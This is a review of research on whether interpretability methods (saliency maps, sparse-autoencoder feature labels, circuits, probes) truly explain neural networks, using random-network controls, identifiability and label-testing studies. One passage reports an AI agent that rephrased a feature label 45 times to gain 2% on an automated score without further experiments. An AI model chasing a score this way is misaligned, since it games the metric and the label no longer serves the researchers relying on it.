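Two of the methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and a variant of GradCAM based on it failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information from any network.

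When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, another popular method, the map's positive and negative scores soon lost any relation to the original ones as the weights became random. But the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies its scores by the brightness of the picture. They warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

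Other researchers have questioned how much a failed check shows about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task and the images. It tested guided backpropagation on pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. The method highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A picture of a single bird may have little else to highlight, so the maps of trained and random networks can look alike even if the method works.

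### Labels for language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this kind of check on feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026). They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They compared each trained model with three untrained versions. The first was the model at step 0, before training began. In the second, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

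They also needed a control in which labelling should fail, so they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token. Even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of every version and picked 100 features at random from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and then judged them by fuzzing. The team plotted how many incorrectly marked excerpts the judge accepts as it accepts more of the correctly marked ones. The area under each curve is the chance that the judge rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

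In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed close to chance. Detection scores showed much the same pattern. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not change the results, and neither did varying their size and sparsity.

Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ, so they also measured how widely each feature spreads its activity over different tokens. If p_i is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

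H = −Σ p_i log p_i

A feature's token entropy is zero if it fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In trained models, entropy increased from the early layers to the later ones. In the random versions it stayed low throughout, which means most features responded to one or a few tokens.

The paper prints 16 randomly chosen features for most versions of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The averages below come from this very small sample, but they follow the same pattern as the full results.

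| Version | Mean fuzzing score | Labels scoring at least 0.8 | Mean entropy, layers 0–12 | Mean entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 10 of 16 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control, noise as input | 0.49 | 0 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

A researcher who accepted every label scoring at least 0.8 would have accepted more from the random networks than from the trained one. High entropy alone would be no better a guide, because many of the control's features have it too. The trained models differed in having some features with both high entropy and a high score. One feature in layer 16 of the trained model is hard to explain as a response to one familiar token. It fires on numbers in several European street addresses, and its label, about numbers that serve as identifiers,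 scored 0.957.

Some of the labels for random networks are plain and accurate. One correctly describes the word "vegetables" as appearing consistently. Others add a story to a simple fact. In one random network, a feature that fires on the word "hand" received a label about body parts and held objects, "often implying direct human action or involvement". But in three of the five printed excerpts, the word is part of "on the other hand". The label still scored 0.917, presumably because the judge only had to detect that the marked word was "hand".

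A stranger label, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946 for a feature whose printed excerpts show it firing on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". The labeller may have seen other excerpts that contained thanks, since several features of the random networks respond to two or more unrelated tokens. But someone who saw only the score would not have known that anything was odd.

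Labels for the trained model also add meaning to strings of letters, so the problem isn't limited to random networks. One feature fires on "Kre" in surnames such as Kreep and Kreber, but its label, which scored 0.961, describes words starting with "Re" that indicate "repetition, return, or renewal".

For the control, however, the labeller mostly wrote vague descriptions of articles, prepositions and other common words, and once wrote that no grammatical function stood out. These labels scored close to chance. Automatic labelling can therefore distinguish a feature with a consistent trigger from one with none, even though its scores do not distinguish learned features from unlearned ones.

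A language model wrote all these labels. Human labellers might have been more suspicious of a dictionary in which nearly every feature fired on a single word, or they might have written the same labels. To find out, someone could mix features from a null network into a human labeller's queue.

### What a random network preserves

A defender of feature labels can reply that many of the labels for random networks are true. "Fires on the word 'vegetables'" correctly describes a feature that does so, even if the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues accept this. They suggest that a random network performs a simple computation, passing on the structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may be interpreting that computation faithfully.

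A short piece of algebra shows how this could work. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few items from a long list, as when a text contains only a few of the many words it could have contained. Then x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and D holds a direction for each item. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is still the same sparse list, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover it. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks with such steps, and found that the sparse structure remained and sometimes became more pronounced. They leave open whether this explains their results for full language models. But the control result fits this explanation, because labelling failed when the same word no longer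 had the same vector.

On this account, few of the labels are confabulations if they are meant only to describe when a feature is active. If the feature had fired on "circuit" instead of "vegetables", the label would have changed too. But "the model has learned the concept of vegetables" would be a confabulation, because a random network leads researchers to the same claim just as readily.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores clearly separated trained one-layer language models from random ones. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low, but it narrowed as the models grew. They suspect that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which make the judge's task easier whether or not the network has learned anything.

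A study of networks that play chess also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think the subject matter explains why results for chess and language differ. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so the input is already divided into meaningful units. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on where the pieces are relative to each other, and a network may have to learn it.

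If a random network already preserves some information, researchers can measure how much a trained one adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this by repeating an analysis on 100 randomized copies of a model. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get just below 0.05.

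*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probing classifiers. Probes for sentiment in film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomized copies at any layer. A comparison with guessing alone would have looked impressive at every layer without showing that training was responsible.

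Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, do better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and random layers preserve it. The comparison shows only where the trained model adds something detectable.

The final example is a report that a language model's activations reveal the latitude and longitude of places it reads about, which might suggest that the model has learned a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings of the place names alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the model the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do seem to add geographical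 information, but much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings.

The random copies in this example kept the trained embeddings, so the test covered only what the later layers add. Copies with random embeddings would have tested whether training as a whole mattered. A researcher has to choose a null network that suits the claim, and the result may change with a different null network.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

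Another possible source of convincing features is the autoencoder itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. They froze random values in either the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points.

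GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to predict which texts would activate them. For one common type of autoencoder, the predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the milder restriction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on this kind of test don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The comparison is less damaging to labels than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. More importantly, the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, was trained freely. When the team froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This control is more relevant to labels that describe when a feature fires, and the fully trained autoencoder clearly outperformed it.

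The small gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is also hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the labels of a single autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The scores varied enough that a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs could easily be noise. Chanin also trained four variants of one type of autoencoder, three times each, and found no clear effect of variant on label scores beyond the variation between training runs. The scores may not be sensitive enough to detect real differences between autoencoders, so a near tie with a partly random one doesn't show that the features are equally good.

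## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

Comparing a trained network with a null network can show that training made a difference, but not which explanation of the difference is right. Several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. An analyst then gives one of them because of the method they used, where they started looking, or the kind of explanation they find natural, and may never learn that the others exist. The result can look much like confabulation even if the analyst was careful.

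In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the observations could in principle determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this idea to explanations. It scores each explanation, or surrogate model, by its average error on the researcher's chosen questions. The task of explaining a network is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

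The paper describes four ways an interpretation can fail, and three of them usually leave signs an analyst can look for. If the estimate is noisy, repeating the analysis gives different answers. If no permitted explanation fits, even the best one has a high error. If the researcher measured one thing and made a claim about another, a null network will often do as well as the trained one. Non-identifiability is harder to notice because the explanation the analyst chose may have no error.

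### Thin evidence and redundant mechanisms

The paper identifies two sources of the problem. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to distinguish the candidate explanations. For example, Lee and colleagues place the neuron that could stand for "doctor" or "male" in a model that translates English into Spanish, where it makes the model translate "the doctor" as the masculine "el doctor". If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model is guessing gender from a profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If it stands for "male", this neuron is not evidence of bias. The available text supports both conclusions equally.

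A behaviour is overdetermined when the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce it alone. More text of the same kind won't single out one explanation, because all of these mechanisms are real.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing underspecification by narrowing the class of permitted explanations, for instance by limiting their complexity. For overdetermination, it recommends running more tests on the network, usually by changing its parts one at a time.

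### Two circuits that compute the same function

The same paper works through a very small case. A network has one input X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either part is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

A researcher wants to know which circuit makes a network's output match its input, X. They test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The output still equals X when they keep only A, only B, or both.

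The table gives each circuit's error when X is 1 half the time. The first column covers normal operation, and the others cover experiments in which someone forces a part to a fixed value.

| Proposed circuit | Normal operation | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 0 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
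| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Observing normal operation rules out only the empty circuit. In this case, preferring the simplest explanation discards the only one that passes every test. It also gives no reason to choose A over B, since they play identical roles.

Suppose an analyst tries circuit A first, finds that it reproduces the behaviour and stops. Their claim that A is sufficient depends on the network, but they would have claimed that A is the only circuit that reproduces the behaviour whether or not B existed. By the definition used here, that second claim is a confabulation, even though A passed the analyst's test.

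These interventions settle the question, because forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the input, and someone who believed in B alone would not predict that. If at least one candidate is perfect, adding questions can shorten the list of perfect candidates but never lengthen it. But in this example the researcher knows which two parts to test. In a large network, a backup mechanism may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will reveal it.

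### Counting the explanations of toy networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common the problem is, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. They searched for explanations in two ways, both modelled on current practice.

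In the first approach, the researchers looked for circuits that gave the right answers without the rest of the network, then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons where changing the neurons had the same effect as changing an intermediate step in one of the algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

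They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another network of the same size. One neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is. An analyst who sets the threshold between "off" and "on" at 0.777 will say the neuron means "not both". An analyst who sets it at 0.987 will say it means "exactly one", which would mean the network has already solved the problem by that point. Both interpretations are consistent with the rest of the circuit.

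The totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because some of the 24 interpretations disagree only about a combination of neuron values that none of the four possible inputs produces. In other respects the counts are too low, because in the main experiments the team skipped larger circuits and did not consider logic gates spread over several neurons.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians leave out networks for which a method found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the second kind.

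Large networks may allow fewer competing explanations than this suggests. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain even one.

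Recent studies have looked for the same problem in other networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so even the size of the circuit couldn't be inferred from correct behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in trained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A circuit may therefore be unique for some answers but not others, and a researcher who finds only one on easy questions can't assume there is only one on hard questions.

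### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined causal abstraction, a popular standard for deciding whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The main test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange accuracy.

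To know what to copy, the researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. A program usually learns this map, and most researchers allow only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map aligns the two perfectly.

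They then tried it on language models. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two larger ones learned the task in training. But with a complex enough map, interchange accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights at every size.

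These networks could not do the task, so they can't have been using the algorithm. The score was probably perfect because a random network still preserves most of the information in the sentence, and the map learns to turn that information into whatever state produces the required answer. An analyst who saw only the score would attribute the map's work to the network.

The result is less troubling for researchers who use linear maps. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. The complex maps also did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data, so testing on new names revealed the false match. But a researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is some evidence against this as a general rule, and they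 know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

### Feature dictionaries from different seeds

Researchers encounter the problem more routinely with sparse autoencoders. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary lists the concepts a model really uses, training with a different seed should produce nearly the same dictionary.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of features on the same model, with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if each dictionary had a close counterpart for it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction it adds to the output. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% were shared. For a much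 smaller model, the figure was 42%. When the team trained nine dictionaries for that smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One feature, about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in another dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.10, and was labeled as being about characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. An analyst with the second dictionary might never have thought to name the legal feature.

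The two dictionaries may be compatible, since both features could be real even if each dictionary includes only some of what is there. Paulo and Belrose nevertheless conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps partly because each autoencoder had only 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders share more of their features.

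Unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions than stable ones and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. When the team repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although some labels still had high detection scores. Stability therefore reflects an effect of training that label scores can miss.

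How repeatable the features are also depends on the type of autoencoder. With about the same number of active features, only 0.3% of an older type's features were unstable, but it captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations instead of 89%. Switching to the older type therefore gives more repeatable features but a less accurate reconstruction of the activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found some order among the unstable features. Individual directions rarely came back, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the model's activations in every run. Similarly, two people can use different axes to describe a location on the same flat map, one by how far north and east it is and the other by how far north-east and north-west. If several features share a region in this way, each seed may produce different axes, and a label that accurately describes one axis doesn't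 show that the model uses it.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Human analysts reach different conclusions from the same data even when they are experts and someone else has chosen the question. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 research teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. All but one team had published this kind of research. Each team used its normal methods and had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

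No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For three others, only 5.7% did for each, and for the remaining five, the figure was between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% if teams had split evenly. Even for the least supported hypotheses, four teams reported a significant result, and any of those teams could have written a normal-looking paper about it.

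The researchers also ran markets in which people bet on what share of teams would find each result. Members of the teams expected an average of about 60%, but the true average was below a third. They overestimated it even though they had analysed the data themselves.

Non-identifiability explains only some of this variation. Some teams made modelling errors that reversed the pattern in their brain maps. Many others had very similar maps but drew different conclusions. The researchers suspected that these teams had set different thresholds for a significant result or drawn the borders of a region differently, so they applied one thresholding method and one set of borders to every team's maps. The results still varied about as much as before. When the researchers combined the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. The teams' maps agreed more than their conclusions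 did, much as unstable features can lie in the same region but have different directions.

Analysts agreed more in a later study, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which compared 38 analyses of brain data from fNIRS, a method that measures blood oxygen with light. At least 80% of the analyses agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people. Circuit research may be closer to the earlier case of wide disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence for a circuit often doesn't hold up under changes of method that a reasonable researcher might make.

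### Can several accounts be true at different levels?

One reply is that a complex system has many true descriptions. An engineer can explain a calculator by the sums it does, the procedure it follows or the currents in its chips, and these explanations are compatible. Philosophers of science call this view explanatory pluralism. Méloux and colleagues accept it, and count explanations as incompatible only if they answer the same question at the same level of detail but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

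One way to check whether two explanations conflict is to compare their predictions for the same experiment. In the network with two copies of the input, "the output matches the input" and "either A or B is enough" can both be true, because the second explains the first in more detail. But "only A matters" and "only B matters" predict different results from forcing A to 0, so they conflict even if someone calls one of them a higher-level explanation.

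Researchers can keep part of an explanation by describing the network at a coarser level. If unstable features occupy the same region in every run, a researcher can make claims about the region instead of single directions. Similarly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters carried out the same function. In that case, a description of the function may hold even if a list of the parts responsible does not. Researchers have to check each case, because *Explanation Multiplicity* tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.

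Sometimes two explanations conflict about what exists but predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and an analyst could choose in the same way between two feature labels that no experiment can distinguish.

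The labels "doctor" and "male," however, lead to different predictions about a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, so no choice of level makes both correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would have the researcher report both labels until someone runs that sentence through the model.

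## Do labels predict when a feature will be active?

Running new inputs through the network is also the simplest way to test a single label. A label describes what activates a feature, so it is wrong if the feature is inactive on inputs that fit the label or activates on inputs that don't. Researchers need inputs the labeller hasn't seen, because almost any label will fit the excerpts it was written to describe.

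### The same neuron in different datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences in one dataset that most strongly activated a neuron of BERT. People who read them often saw a clear pattern. When the team repeated this with another dataset, people saw a different clear pattern for the same neuron. The team traced this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

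Each label could be accurate for its own dataset. A neuron that responds to something complicated might fire mainly on song titles in one collection of text and mainly on dates in another. An analyst who had only the first collection would call it a song-title neuron and have no reason to doubt the label, even though the pattern came partly from the choice of text.

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron fires on all strings that refer to some concept, and on no others. An explanation is wrong by this standard if the neuron doesn't fire on a string that fits it (a false positive) or fires on a string that doesn't (a false negative). Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. The standard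 is strict, but readers will probably interpret an unqualified label the same way.

### Human experts and two automated methods

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared human experts with two automated methods in a post on the forum LessWrong. They first checked labels from Delphi, an open-source EleutherAI library that carries out the usual labelling procedure. They examined 50 features from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and judged that 19 of the labels (38%) failed at least one of their criteria.

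Only two of the 19 labels were factually wrong. One described a feature as detecting "short substrings", when it fired on tokens ending in "u". Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the inputs to features that are better described by their effect on the output. The other three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words to list days and times that could have been listed in 14. The failure rate is therefore between 4% and 38%, depending on what counts as a failure.

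Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model with tools for investigating features. It could look at examples from the whole range of activation, write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, and search for counterexamples to its own hypothesis. One feature did not activate on sentences about music videos, which showed that it responded to recorded evidence and not to the word "video" in general.

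The human experts had similar tools on Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and amplify features. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the automatic labels and judged the labels from all three sources. The table shows the average scores on 27 features. The embedding test compares a label's meaning with that of the excerpts, without a judge applying the label as a rule.

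| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Overall average | Features on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The experts' labels scored 27 points below Delphi's on detection and only eight points above chance. This is surprising, since Paulo and colleagues had found that human and machine labels scored about equally well. Either the experts misunderstood many of the features, or the judge could not use their labels.

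For example, Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and this label scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", but their label scored 59%.

If the judge applied Delphi's label literally, nearly all the active excerpts must have contained "so far", and nearly all the inactive ones must have lacked it. The experts' label covers the same phrase and two rarer ones, "thus far" and "to date", so a judge who applied it literally would also have said yes to nearly every active excerpt. Assuming half the excerpts were inactive, that judge would have scored as low as 59% only if more than three-quarters of the inactive ones contained "thus far" or "to date". That is very unlikely, so the score was probably low because the judge had trouble reading the experts' label.

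This doesn't prove the experts right. If hardly any of the excerpts contained "thus far" or "to date", the test could not show whether the feature fires on those phrases. Testing the feature on a few dozen new sentences that contain them would show whether it does.

The experts thought another feature responded to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, but their label scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label proved accurate in manual testing, but someone who tests a label by hand also chooses the examples and decides what counts as nonstandard.

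Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring penalizes careful qualifications. Experts who look at weaker activations find exceptions and add them to the label, and the judge has trouble applying the more detailed label. The embedding scores support this, because the experts came within two points of the automated methods when no judge had to apply their labels. The automated methods may also have benefited from having the same model write and judge their labels. But a label is partly meant to let readers predict what the feature will do, and even a true label fails at this if most readers misapply it. Giving people the same detection test would show whether only the model has this difficulty.

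The scores also shaped the agent's behaviour. In one investigation, it tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its label 45 times trying to improve the score by 2%, without running any more experiments. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. Because the highest score is partly due to luck, a label chosen this way needs a fresh test.

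All three sources did worse on features that respond to many different tokens. The best label for each feature averaged 91.6% overall when a single token accounted for at least half of the feature's activity, but 76.7% for features whose activity was spread most widely across tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that some features have no clean one-sentence description. It also means that the easiest features to label well are the kind that Heap and colleagues found many of in networks with random weights.

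### Why the strongest examples mislead

Parkhamchuk and Payne report that more than 98% of a feature's activations fall below the top range that labellers usually see, and that these weaker activations look much noisier. A label that fits the top examples may therefore describe only a small and unusually consistent part of what the feature does.

Studies that ask people to rate labels often have the same problem. They show raters the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label matches. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall (what share of the inputs that activate the neuron fit the label) and ignores precision (what share of the inputs that fit the label activate the neuron).

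Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs includes 50 dogs, ten of them huskies, and a neuron fires only on the huskies. The label "dogs" fits every photograph that activates the neuron, so raters who see only those photographs will give it the highest rating. But the neuron doesn't fire on the other 40 dogs, and the correlation between "shows a dog" and "the neuron fires" is only 0.44.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore score labels by their correlation with the neuron's activity on all images:

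ρ = average over images of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here a is the neuron's activation on an image and c is the probability that the image shows the concept in the label. The bars mark averages and the σs are standard deviations. Measuring c for every image in a standard test collection would cost about $600 per label. False positives are also a problem when a concept is rare. The team's crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if one image in a thousand shows the concept, workers will wrongly mark about 150 images as showing it for each one they mark correctly.

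The team reduced the cost by choosing images that would affect the correlation most, mainly those that strongly activated the neuron and that a cheap image model rated as likely to fit the label. They then reweighted the results to correct for this selection. Two workers judged each of 90 images per label, and the team used Bayes' theorem to combine their answers with the image model's predictions. With these savings, they could test 1,000 labels for $720, covering five labelling methods and 100 neurons in each of two image networks.

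The best method's labels had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activity, and the other four methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. The best method chose each label from a fixed list of concepts, but it was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activation. Two methods that used language models to write more elaborate labels did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and produce labels that are too specific.

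These correlations are very low, but errors by the crowd workers probably reduced them. Single neurons may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case no short label could have predicted their activity well. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that labels based on top examples would work better for autoencoder features.

If a feature responds to several things, researchers can give it several labels. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of each feature's activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning and had a language model label each group. One neuron that earlier researchers had said might have a single meaning responded to quantities, indefinite articles and other things.

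Kopf and colleagues ran the detection test in reverse. They had a language model write ten new texts to fit each label, then compared the feature's activity on these with its activity on 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a text written to fit the label activates the feature more strongly than a random one does. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of five labels for each neuron scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for a single label from an earlier method. But the average over all five labels was only 0.65, so much of the improvement may come from picking the best of five.

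For autoencoder features, even the best of the five labels averaged 0.57 in one model and 0.54 in another, and single labels from an existing method did at least as well. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and a sparse feature is often at exactly zero on both texts, so these low scores don't show that the labels predict almost nothing. In a separate check, labels scored worse on the lower three-quarters of a feature's activation range than on the top quarter, which is consistent with Parkhamchuk and Payne's observations.

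### Near misses and shared labels

Text that activates a feature more weakly can show that its label is too narrow, while near-misses that don't activate the feature can show that the label is too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose non-activating sentences by their similarity to the activating ones. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that these similar sentences are more effective at falsifying them.

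The husky neuron shows how much the choice of negatives matters. A judge given the label "dogs" says yes to all ten huskies. Of the 990 photographs that don't activate the neuron, 950 contain no dog, so the judge is right about 96% of them and the balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0.96) = 0.98. If the researcher uses only the 40 other dogs as negatives, the judge gets all of them wrong and the score falls to 0.5. The label "huskies" would score 1 on both tests.

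Near misses lower the scores of most labels, including good ones, so a score of 0.7 against near misses may be more impressive than 0.9 against random text. Researchers can compare two labels fairly only if they use the same negatives for both.

A label can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from two language models, using labels that human experts had written for an earlier study. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 features.

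McCann measures how much uncertainty remains once someone has read a label. If n_a features out of N have label a, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

H = Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

A label that belongs to only one feature adds nothing to this sum, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. A label shared by 101 features leaves about 6.7 bits of uncertainty. The average for the whole collection was 2.85 bits, about the same as a choice among seven equally likely features.

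Several features can correctly share a label. The "plural nouns" features come from two models and 18 layers, and a network may well pass the same information from one layer to the next. But the experts knew of differences that the labels left out. In their notes, they described some of these features as active in algebra, others in scientific writing, and one as mainly active on objects of prepositions, adding "not sure if spurious". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes with hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Someone who saw only the labels would have missed these caveats.

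McCann proposes two ways to penalize shared labels, but has not tested either. The one that takes less work divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This seems too harsh, because a true label's score would drop from 0.95 to below 0.01 if 101 features shared it, even if it described each of them well.

The other test is more promising. For each feature, a researcher finds its neighbours, the features with the most similar activity, then picks pairs of texts in which one activates only the original feature and the other activates only a neighbour. A judge reads the original feature's label and says which text is more likely to activate that feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge can only guess. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary detection test.

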